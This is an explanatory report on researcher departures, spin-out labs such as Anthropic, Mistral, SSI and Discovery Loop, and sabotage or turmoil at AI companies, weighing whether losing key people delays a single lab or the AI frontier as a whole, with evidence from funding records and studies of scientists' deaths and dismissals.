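# Slowing AI progress through sabotage and the loss of talent: the record of researcher departures and turmoil at AI labs

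## What it means to slow an AI lab, and what it means to slow AI

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They hire from the same small group of researchers, and for years senior people have moved between labs or left to start their own, as the OpenAI researchers who founded Anthropic did. Some labs have also had public fights over who controls them, and at least one AI company has accused an employee of sabotaging its work.

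A lab can lose half a year while the rest of the industry loses no time, so evidence of a delay at one company may be useless for judging whether AI progress as a whole has slowed. Whether anyone intended the delay is a separate question, because a researcher who leaves for better pay can set a company back as much as one who leaves to slow it down.

### How a lab makes a model

A model learns from data in a training run, a long computation on thousands of specialised chips. Training has two main stages. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge of the world, and posttraining then refines it for particular domains (The Information, *Google Plans New 'Frozen' Chip to Run Its AI Models*).

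The final training run, which produces the model a lab releases, accounts for a fairly small share of spending on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, including only some $500 million on the final runs for models it released. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic data (training material that AI models generate), basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research computing costs when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took about 23% of those costs at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. The error bars are wide, but final runs took a minority of the spending at all three companies. OpenAI has since committed about $50 billion to computing for all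 purposes in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

Most of a lab's research computing goes to finding out what works, and that depends on researchers, who decide which experiments get chips and judge whether a trick that helped a small model will also help a big one. Few people do this work. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, which draws on off-the-record talks with lab leaders, lists keeping the core modelling team small among the habits of the most effective groups, even when the company around it keeps growing.

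Researchers and engineers at AI labs write down only part of what they know. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) defines tacit knowledge as information that only some of them have, and says it is often very helpful, and sometimes necessary, for training advanced models.

Knowledge of how to build these models extends beyond a dozen or so researchers, though. Former employees and others told Reuters that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository and much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, according to the Reuters report published in The Indian Express as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Anybody with access to the code could read the details of projects they had no part in. OpenAI says it holds much of its most sensitive work separately, under strict controls. Labs guard some facts more closely, above all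 a model's architecture, or internal design. In autumn 2026 Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, an AI safety nonprofit, access much like an employee's, but excluded architectures because of the risk of leaks, Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports. A departing researcher can remember such a design but can't take the lab's chips.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much know-how matters compared with chips. They used a regression on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to explain each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by the computing used to train it, its release period and the company that built it. Company-specific technique, the "secret sauce", explained 14–18% of the differences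 across all the models. At the frontier, computing accounted for 80–90% of performance. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best model of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85% with nearly 5,000 times the computing. Based on the regression, the extra computing alone would have produced an even larger gain.

On this evidence, a lab that keeps its chips keeps most of its advantage. But the regression gives each company one fixed effect for the whole period, so it can't be used to measure what happens when a team leaves halfway through a project. Mertens and colleagues also found that a single company can train two models that differ more than fortyfold in how efficiently they turn computing into performance, so good or bad judgment could still make a large difference. And they had to leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before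 answering and have led the field since late 2024.

### Leaving, quarrelling and wrecking

People leave labs for many reasons, including pay, freedom, disagreements and exhaustion. An ordinary departure, which analysts also call organic, is one where the person leaves for such reasons of their own and nobody is trying to harm the lab. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* recounts that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, saying that the role was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Within days, she was reported to be rejoining OpenAI. Other people who leave in the ordinary way start a new company in the same field, called a spin-out. For example, two former Anthropic researchers founded Mirendil to apply AI to science. It is part of a wave of young companies that The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup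 Mirendil to tackle scientific research* calls neo-labs. The term "neolab" usually means a recent, heavily funded spin-out that puts research before products.

Poaching means recruiting staff directly from a competitor. The term describes what the recruiter does, so for the person who moves, it can still be an ordinary departure. In January 2026 OpenAI announced the return of two more Thinking Machines co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, and of the researcher Sam Schoenholz. An OpenAI executive said the move had been in progress for several weeks, according to Storyboard18's *Mira Murati's thinking machines loses co-founders as senior leaders return to OpenAI* (2026).

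A schism is a conflict over aims or control that divides a lab's leaders or staff. The standard example is OpenAI in 2023, when chief scientist Ilya Sutskever supported the removal of chief executive Sam Altman. According to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*, Altman returned, and Sutskever later resigned over the company's commercial direction and co-founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence.

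In a protest departure, an employee openly leaves or refuses work in order to slow or change what the lab does. Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and a few months at Anthropic, then resigned in September 2026. In a public message, he accused both companies of racing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself. Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), an interview by the news agency AFP, adds that he left before his Anthropic shares vested.

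Deliberate interference is any action meant to weaken a lab's work, whether by damaging the work or by drawing away the people who do it. One example is predatory hiring, in which a company hires a competitor's best engineer and then gives her nothing to do. Sabotage is interference that damages the work itself, meaning code, data, equipment or facilities. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accused an intern of sabotaging its model training in 2024. Theft by copying is not sabotage, because it leaves the original intact. In January 2026, according to The Indian Express, a jury convicted a former Google employee of this kind of theft, for stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China.

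Most of these labels depend on intent, which is often the hardest part to establish. Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, failed, and then hired Daniel Gross, one of its co-founders. Outsiders can't tell from the hire whether Meta simply wanted his work or may also have been happy to weaken a company it couldn't buy.

### Delay to the lab and delay to the frontier

Suppose two labs improve at the same steady speed, with lab B two months behind lab A, and then A stops altogether. The delay to the lab is unlimited, since A will never finish its next model. The delay to the frontier, meaning how much later the best model anywhere arrives, is only two months. A's last model remains the world's best for two months, until B reaches the same level and continues to improve. The model that A would have finished in month six comes from B in month eight, and every later advance is also two months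 late.

The same limit applies to a milder setback. Suppose A loses key people and drops to half speed. After four months, it has made only two months' progress, and B overtakes it. The delay to the frontier then stops growing at two months, which was A's lead. If A instead loses three weeks and then recovers its speed, the frontier is delayed by three weeks. As long as B's speed doesn't change, the delay to the frontier is the time A loses or the lead A had, whichever is smaller.

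But B's speed may well change, because A's people may join it. If they bring enough knowledge to close the gap at once, the frontier loses no time. If they instead bring skill that makes B work a quarter faster from then on, B reaches A's last level after 1.6 months, catches up with A's old schedule by month eight, and then runs ahead of it. The model due in month twelve arrives more than three weeks early, so A's collapse has sped AI up. The figure of a quarter is invented, but researchers do move between rival labs. Within a single month in 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, Axios reports. B may also gain very little if it lacks the chips to test the newcomers' ideas.

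Two months looks like the right order of magnitude for a lab's lead. The nearest thing to a common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines a model's scores on many standard tests into a single number. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Since February 2024 the top model has changed 17 times, and the median model has held the top place for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A model's time at the top only approximates a lab's lead, because a lab can overtake its own model and may have a better one that it hasn't released.

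A two-month delay is also hard to measure. By Epoch AI's figures, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so two months of progress is a little over two points. The 90% confidence interval around o1's score alone is almost three points wide. Converting points into months is also imprecise. In 2026 the best open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on average, which would be nearly seven months at 14 points a year, but Epoch AI puts the actual lag at four. A delay of a few weeks at the frontier could easily go undetected in the index.

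The maximum delay is longer if several labs stop together. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. By the same reasoning, AI progress would be delayed by about seven months if all the American labs stopped.

That figure depends much more on the assumption that the follower's speed doesn't change. Followers learn from leaders' publications and from rumours, they train on the output of leaders' models, and sometimes it helps just to know that a thing can be done. Anthropic says, in a claim Denain and Wu cite, that MiniMax drew more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. A follower that depends on such help will slow down when the leader stops, so the delay will be longer than the gap between them, though nobody knows by how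 much. Denain and Wu expected companies that copy to need fewer experiments and so to use a larger share of their computing on final runs; MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. A lab that can follow closely on a small budget for chips may also be unable to lead on one. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. The two-month estimate is most reliable for labs that could each make progress without the other.

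### Who would want a lab slowed

Rival firms have the most obvious motive to slow a single lab. A company that cripples the leader hopes to take its place, so it does not want AI progress as a whole to stop.

A rival state worried about American AI would gain little by slowing a single American company, because the next company would take the lead within weeks or months. It would have to slow all of the leading American labs, or at least whichever one was about to pull well ahead of the others.

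People who fear AI need the whole frontier to slow down, so a setback that only changes which labs are ahead doesn't help them. Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind in July 2026 over its contract with the Pentagon, wants OpenAI and Anthropic each to slow down on their own, but he told NDTV in *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) that no single lab can fix the problem and that the United States and China will have to coordinate. Coxon told AFP that only political action will slow the companies. People still at the labs share the fear. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how, within days, the heads of frontier labs were themselves calling for a slowdown. Because so many people have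 this motive, it is very weak evidence of who would act on it.

There are roughly four views on how sabotage, departures and turmoil at AI labs affect the pace of AI. One is that frontier research depends on a few people, so a lab that loses them falls behind. Another is that people who leave spread their know-how, which speeds up AI as a whole. Some strategists expect states to sabotage one another's AI projects before they let a rival get decisively ahead, and a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would turn that threat into a deterrent. Finally, some researchers believe they can slow AI by quitting or refusing to do the work.

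## Researchers who left AI labs to found rivals

Seven people left OpenAI in December 2020 and launched Anthropic four weeks later. In November 2026 it became the first frontier lab to list on a stock exchange, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts its market value after the first day of trading at about $1.3 trillion. None of the other spin-outs has come close to that value, but their investors have the example in mind. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that funds such companies, presents OpenAI and Anthropic in its essay *The Rise of the NeoLab* as "existence proofs" that a new team can reach the frontier from scratch.

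### Anthropic

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016. He ran its safety team and another team that studied scaling laws, the regular way models improve with more data, computing power and size. His sister Daniela joined in 2018 and rose to vice president of safety and policy. They left with Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish, Jack Clark and Tom Brown, who had been among OpenAI's first 20 employees. The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic* cites New York Times reporting that Kaplan and Olah had once shared a house with the Amodeis in San Francisco. OpenAI lost a team whose members knew and trusted one another, which is probably harder to replace than seven unconnected employees.

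The press usually describes Anthropic's split from OpenAI as a dispute over safety. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the founders worried that OpenAI, under Sam Altman, was not on a path to develop AI safely. Daniela Amodei has similarly said that the founders wanted an organisation that put safety and responsibility first. Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* (2026) recounts that Dario Amodei told TIME he hoped Anthropic's existence would cause "other organizations to become more like us".

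He gave a rather different emphasis to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024. He rejected the popular explanations that the group left because it objected to OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or to selling the technology. He had helped to commercialise OpenAI's GPT-3 himself. He told Fridman that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own, which is a complaint about who was in charge at least as much as about safety.

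In December 2020, OpenAI said it supported the move and expected the new project to do less product development and more research, which it did for two years. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a first round of $124 million in May 2021, and Anthropic raised another $580 million in April 2022, when it had about 40 staff, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). Much of the early money came from people close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to make charitable giving as efficient as possible. They included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX paid $500 million for non-voting shares.

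Anthropic could have released its model Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Rajiv Singh's *Anthropic* (2026), the founders held Claude back because they feared starting an AI race, but OpenAI started one anyway. Claude came out in March 2023, 27 months after the founders had left OpenAI.

Since then Anthropic has grown faster than anyone seems to have planned for. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, roughly 13 times the level of a year earlier, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Its net loss for the same months was $104 billion, but $94.3 billion of that reflected changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly notes that became more valuable as Anthropic did. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculates from the share prospectus that the company had raised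 $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the flotation then raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June.

### Mistral

Mistral is the best-known European spin-out. Arthur Mensch left Google DeepMind in 2023 and founded the company in Paris with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had left Meta. Lample and Lacroix had worked on LLaMA, the model that established Meta's reputation in open AI, and Mensch had worked on DeepMind's research into how much data a model of a given size needs. The founders wanted to release open-weight models and to give Europe a lab of its own.

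Investors put €105 million into Mistral within weeks, before it had built anything. Its first model, Mistral 7B, came out in September 2023, about five months after the founding. The model was small, but on tests that Mistral published, it beat a Meta model nearly twice its size. Anthropic took 27 months to release a public product, but the cases aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic chose to wait and Mistral's founders had just built a similar model for another company.

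In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, led a €1.7 billion funding round for Mistral at a valuation of €11.7 billion. Observer (2026) put all three founders on its July list of the people who control the flow of capital in AI. But by Epoch AI's index, Mistral has never had the world's best model.

### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after backing the failed removal of Altman, and announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June. The company's website promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", so SSI has nothing to sell until it succeeds. It still raised $1 billion within four months and later reached a reported valuation of $32 billion. Nvidia then invested another $5 billion, which brought the total raised to $8 billion. These figures come from The Economist, as cited by Akshita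 Singh (2026) in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

Sutskever has been candid about how little he can promise. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that he had some promising ideas he wanted to investigate, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*. He also argued that AI was returning to an "age of research" after five years of progress through scaling. SSI is therefore a bet on a research direction as well as on safety.

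Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left in September 2024, saying she wanted to "create the time and space to do my own exploration" (quoted in Observer's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's A.I. Startup Hits $12B Valuation*, 2025). Altman told staff he wouldn't pretend such an abrupt change was natural, but that her reasons made sense to him, including that a slower exit would have leaked. Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Nearly two-thirds of its team had worked at OpenAI, according to the Reuters report in BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia and Jane Street back Mira Murati's AI start-up* (2025).

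Thinking Machines had no product or revenue when it raised about $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025. That autumn it released its first product, Tinker, which researchers and developers use to fine-tune models, that is, to train existing models further for their own purposes. At launch, Tinker worked on open-weight models that other companies had trained, so Murati's team had a useful service within a year but no frontier model. Several co-founders have since returned to OpenAI.

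### The wave of 2025 and 2026

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's chief AI scientist, announced in November 2025 that he would leave to start a company. He had argued for years that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, would not lead to human-level intelligence, and he wanted to build systems that understand the physical world, remember and plan. LeCun described the parting as amicable, and Meta was to be a partner of the new company, AMI Labs (short for Advanced Machine Intelligence). It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Daily AI Bites (2026), a minor news site. AllMind's *Meta, Google, OpenAI among Big Tech firms seeing top staff leaving* puts the round at $1 billion. AMI Labs had no product at the time.

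David Silver, who had led DeepMind's work on programs that taught themselves chess and Go, raised even more. He secured a $1.1 billion seed round (a company's first substantial outside investment) for Ineffable Intelligence within months of founding it. Another DeepMind scientist, Tim Rocktäschel, was reportedly seeking up to $1 billion for Recursive Superintelligence. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who pioneered the use of AI to design chips, founded the similarly named but separate Ricursive Intelligence. It started in December 2025 with $35 million and, by AllMind's count, had raised a total of $335 million after a second round.

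Two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI, which raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build an open model. In October 2026, Mowshowitz noted in *AI #190* that Nvidia was going to buy the company. Chipmakers have invested in companies throughout this record and are now buying them too. Nvidia also sells the hardware on which a neolab spends much of its money.

Other spin-outs have come from young labs. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, started xAI in 2023 with researchers from several established labs. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Observer. xAI's founding team has since broken up, and some of its members have started two newer companies, Epochal and River AI. Mirendil is a spin-out from Anthropic.

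The most senior group to leave any lab left Google on 5 August 2026, when Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals departed to found Discovery Loop. Dean had been at Google since 1999 and was its chief scientist. He and Ghemawat had designed much of the software that lets Google's services run across thousands of machines. Le was a founding member of the research team Google Brain, and Vinyals worked at Google DeepMind. The company wants to automate the cycle of proposing a hypothesis, running the experiment, judging the result and learning from it, and plans to start with research on machine learning itself.

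On 2 December Discovery Loop closed a $1.2 billion seed round led by Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, and LeCun also invested. The company had 43 staff and had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which AI agents work on its models and infrastructure. It was sharing early results with a few companies. Dean gave no valuation or product date, according to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026). He claimed that each member of the team was at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knew, but published no data to support this.

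According to Dean, in its first days the team built its own version control, a distributed file system, a server scheduler and a tool for programming together, all of which Google has had for years. Dean and Ghemawat already knew how to build these tools, but rebuilding them took time that a researcher who moves to an established rival doesn't need.

| Company | Who left, and from where | Reason given, with the old lab's version | Money raised | First product, and latest position |
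|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario and Daniela Amodei and five others, from OpenAI, December 2020 | Safety, and a vision of their own. OpenAI: a research project it supported | $141bn before the flotation, $81.3bn in it | Claude, March 2023. Worth about $1.3tn after its first day of trading |
| Mistral | Mensch from Google DeepMind, Lample and Lacroix from Meta, 2023 | Open models and a European lab | €105m at first, €1.7bn in September 2025 | Mistral 7B, September 2023. Worth €11.7bn in September 2025 |
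| Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever, from OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety ahead of products. Altman: a project that mattered to Sutskever personally | $8bn | Nothing planned before superintelligence. Reported valuation of $32bn |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Murati, from OpenAI, September 2024, with many former colleagues joining her | Room for her own exploration. Altman: abrupt, for understandable reasons | About $2bn | Tinker, autumn 2025. Several co-founders back at OpenAI |
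| AMI Labs | LeCun, from Meta, late 2025 | A different route to intelligence. Meta to be a partner | About $1bn | No product when it raised the money in March 2026 |
| Discovery Loop | Dean, Ghemawat, Le and Vinyals, from Google, August 2026 | Automating research. Alphabet invested | $1.2bn | No product date. 43 staff in December 2026 |

### How many neolabs there are, and how many sell anything

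The Economist counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, which together had raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% of them, or at most ten, had a commercial offering. Just over half had published any code, and much of it was for research demonstrations.

Other counts are far higher. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolabs that raised $40 billion in three years. Leonis Capital, another venture firm, reports that investors have put $94.3 billion into 119 neolabs since 2024, most of them still without revenue. Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (roughly "when valuations become a recruiting tool", 2026) translates the Leonis report into Chinese. Leonis uses a broad definition that includes robotics, world models and AI for science. Both firms earn their money from investments of this kind, and Radical Ventures co-led Discovery Loop's round, so neither has much reason to count conservatively.

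Yet the average is about $790 million per company in both The Economist's count and Leonis Capital's. The two seem to disagree about which companies to call neolabs, and much less about how investors treat them. Funding is also very uneven. SSI and Thinking Machines have together raised about $10 billion, which would be more than two-fifths of The Economist's total if its 29 companies include both.

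None of these counts measures how many researchers the frontier labs have lost. Some neolabs never took any senior staff from those labs. Ben Spector, a 25-year-old Stanford doctoral student, took leave to run Flapping Airplanes, which raised $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion in January 2026. Mint reports that the recruiting frenzy is drawing promising students out of universities, so some of the new companies' talent comes from academia.

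Very few of them can hope to repeat what Anthropic did. It raised almost as much in its flotation as investors gave all of Leonis Capital's 119 companies in nearly three years, and it has committed about $895 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure. If computing explains most of the difference between frontier models, as Mertens and colleagues found, a lab with $1 billion can't win by training a bigger version of the same model. It has to bet that the big labs have missed something. Many neolab founders believe this, and it is also the only case they can make to investors.

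### The reasons founders give

The founders of Anthropic and SSI, two of the best-funded spin-outs, cite safety as their reason for starting them. They had held senior posts at OpenAI and still wanted to build powerful AI, but concluded that they could do so more responsibly elsewhere. Anthropic's founders expected to influence the other labs by competing with them, while Sutskever plans for SSI to go straight to superintelligence without selling products first.

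Control over the work comes up in nearly every account, though founders tend to phrase it more gently, as in Amodei's remark about other people's visions and Murati's wish for room to explore. *DeepMind's Offspring Proliferate*, an article on earlier start-ups by former DeepMind staff, describes top employees who gain valuable experience at a large company and then feel confined there. Anthropic's legal papers show how much control matters to its founders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The share goes to a company owned by the seven founders, who together hold only about 10% of the stock.

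Research direction is the most common reason among those who left in 2025 and 2026. LeCun thinks the leading labs are taking the wrong approach. Dean's complaint is about the slow pace of research. *Four top Google AI researchers form new startup* (Kumar, 2026) reports that he told the New York Times AI could automate what has always been a very human-intensive experimental loop. Goldie and Mirhoseini also think that the years it takes to design a chip are holding the field back.

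Few founders cite money as a reason for leaving. It may still matter to them, because a founder who cited it would look bad to recruits and gain nothing. The report that Sina Tech translates compares pricing a neolab to auctioning the people who leave the big companies. Investors have no revenue or published results to go on, so they look at who the founder is, who has agreed to join and what the last investor paid. A well-known researcher who resigns can therefore start a company valued in the billions.

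### How far to trust what people say when they leave

Researchers who leave a lab to found a rival have reasons to be polite in their farewell messages. Their old employer may hold their shares, and their former colleagues may be the first people they hope to hire. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the press reported them. Polite farewells from OpenAI staff before May 2024 are therefore weak evidence that they left on good terms.

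Nobody could have predicted SSI from Sutskever's farewell message. In May 2024 he wrote that he was confident OpenAI, under Altman's leadership, would build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) that was both safe and beneficial. He had tried to remove Altman six months before, and a month after the message he founded SSI on the premise that safety needs protection from commercial pressure. He may have been sincere, since people do change their minds. Murati's statement is easier to believe but less useful, because her "own exploration" could have meant either a sabbatical or a $12 billion company.

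Founders' later actions are better evidence of their motives, particularly when they gave something up. Anthropic's record supports the safety motive fairly well. It held Claude back, which let OpenAI have the first popular chatbot. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The founders also wrote limits into the company's structure. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the directors, although Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

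The same record does not support the idea that people who leave over safety will develop AI slowly. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and that the company will lose to rivals without it. He also finds that Anthropic will not slow development unilaterally and wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. On the day of the flotation, Dario Amodei pledged to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". The pledge commits Anthropic to wait for its own models to be safe, which is narrower than a promise to hold back so that others can too. Outsiders will be able to judge whether Anthropic keeps the pledge when a finished model fails a safety test and a rival is about to release one.

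Even sincere founders adjust their stated reasons to suit their audience. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound as normal as possible to investors. The company has the opposite incentive when it recruits researchers who worry about AI. Both versions may be true, but it would be a mistake to take either as the founders' private view.

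The forecasts researchers make when they leave have held up worst. OpenAI was repeating what Amodei's group had told it when it said it expected the group to do more research and make fewer products. The group probably believed this. Within three years Anthropic was selling a chatbot, because frontier research cost more than donors and sympathetic investors could supply. Someone who leaves a lab today to do pure research may be equally sincere and face the same costs.

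Statements about safety or scientific freedom are also weaker evidence of a founder's motives in 2026 than they were in 2020, even if they are just as true. When the Anthropic group left, a few researchers without a product could not raise $2 billion, and the group's first round came to $124 million. Their combined stake was worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price in 2026, but that is poor evidence of what motivated them six years earlier. Researchers who leave a lab now know how much such a stake can be worth.

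Either opportunity or upheaval at Google could explain why Discovery Loop's founders left. The founders describe an opportunity too good to miss, Kumar reports that they appeared to leave on good terms, and Alphabet invested in the company. But Alphabet reorganised its AI division the day they left. According to Reuters reporting cited by Infobae, Demis Hassabis gave up his main management role at the same time, and the top version of the newest Gemini model was already late. Dean may have left because of the opportunity, because of the upheaval, or because the upheaval made it a good moment to take the opportunity. Alphabet's investment suggests that nobody was trying to hurt Google, but it doesn't establish why Dean left, since a company that can't keep its chief scientist may still want a share of what he does next.

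None of the founders in this record gave slowing down their old lab as a reason for leaving. Anthropic's founders came closest, since they hoped to change how other labs behave, but they chose to do so by building a competitor. Several later founders said openly that they wanted AI to go faster. Discovery Loop's founders promised to deliver the benefits of new technologies "far sooner", and Ricursive Intelligence (2025) announced at its launch that it would accelerate progress towards superintelligence. By the founders' own accounts, these were all ordinary departures, though they may still have delayed the labs they left considerably.

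## The view that losing key people slows research

A lab can fall behind when it loses a senior researcher who is hard to replace, even though it keeps its chips, its code and nearly all of its staff. There are good reasons to think some people at frontier labs are hard to replace.

### Why a few people might matter so much

A lab's code records how its researchers trained the last model, but seldom which designs they rejected and why, which warning signs turned out to be harmless, or how they guessed that a technique from a small trial would work in a run a thousand times larger. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) note in *Superstar Extinction* that techniques in the life sciences often stay partly unwritten until long after their discovery, and that scientists pass them on within close research teams. A newcomer can read the code in a few days but has to learn the rest from colleagues.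 If the only person who remembers a failed experiment has left, the lab may repeat it.

Such mistakes are expensive because researchers direct so much computing. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research computing outside the final training runs. If losing one good judge of experiments had made a tenth of that computing useless, the company would have wasted about $450 million. The tenth is hypothetical, but even 1% would be about $45 million.

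Experience with the largest runs is also scarce. A researcher can train small models every week, but a company rarely commits a large part of its chips to a single run, and only a few people make the main decisions. Universities can't train replacements for them because they don't have the chips. A lab that loses these people has to promote someone with less experience or hire from one of a few competitors.

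A group that has worked together for years may also achieve more than its members would separately. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) use "team-specific capital" to mean skills, experience and knowledge that are useful only within a particular working relationship. For example, if two researchers have learned when to distrust each other's hunches, that knowledge is no longer useful once one of them leaves.

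### Deaths and dismissals in science

These arguments are hard to test directly on AI labs. People often leave a company because it is already in trouble, so the trouble may explain both the departure and a delay in releasing a model. Economists have therefore studied scientists and inventors who lost colleagues for reasons unrelated to how the research was going.

*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the effects of the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists and of Second World War bombing on German science departments, which lost people, buildings and equipment to varying degrees. Losing 10% of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage persisted in the long run, whereas losing 10% of its buildings and equipment cut output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. Dismissals of star scientists did much more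 harm than the average dismissal.

As the view predicts, people were harder to replace than buildings. But a laboratory building in the 1930s was a much smaller part of research than chips are at OpenAI, which has a $50 billion computing budget for 2026. The Nazi government had also driven out many of the scientists who could have filled the vacant posts, whereas an AI lab can recruit from its competitors. Waldinger measured the loss to German departments, and the loss to science as a whole was smaller because many of the dismissed scientists kept working abroad. The same method applied to an AI lab would measure the delay to that lab but not the delay to the frontier.

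Sudden deaths are a closer match for the loss of a single researcher. Among 10,349 elite American life scientists, Azoulay and colleagues found 112 who had died suddenly, at 67 or younger, while still active in research. They compared 5,267 of these scientists' coauthors, all medical school faculty, with similar coauthors of elite scientists who had not died. After an elite scientist's death, the coauthors' output, weighted by how often other scientists cite the journals they published in, fell by 5–8% and did not recover. The fall was smaller but still statistically significant when papers written with the scientist who died were excluded.

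Most of these coauthors were not working on a project with the star when the star died. On average, they had last published together nine years earlier, so the loss of the star's labor can't explain much of the decline. Azoulay and colleagues also checked whether the stars had mattered mainly because they could help their coauthors win grants, but coauthors of stars with ties to the committees that award federal research money did no worse than the others. The decline was largest among coauthors who worked on topics close to the star's, which suggests that they had relied on the star for ideas.

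Jaravel and colleagues studied a much larger group, using tax and patent records for more than 750,000 American inventors from 1996 to 2012. They identified 4,714 who had died at 60 or younger, matched each with a living inventor of the same age and number of patent applications, and compared the two groups' co-inventors. Eight years after a death, the co-inventors of those who had died earned 4% less, or about $7,000 a year, and produced 15% fewer patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them.

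Most of this loss came from patents that the pair would have produced together. The loss was larger when they had collaborated for longer or more recently, or when more of the survivor's work had been with the deceased. Jaravel and colleagues conclude that partners become more valuable to each other as they learn to work together, and that this matters more than whether they were a good match at first. The average survivor had shared fewer than two patents with the deceased and had filed the last one about six years before the death. A core team at an AI lab, whose members work together every day, would probably lose more.

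The same data give good reason to doubt that a whole lab would suffer. Jaravel and colleagues also looked at inventors who had the same employer as the deceased but had never patented anything with them. These inventors suffered no significant harm, and their patenting rose slightly, possibly because the death left them with more resources or a better chance of promotion. If AI labs are similar, a departure hurts the few people who worked closely with the leaver, and others at the lab make up part of the loss.

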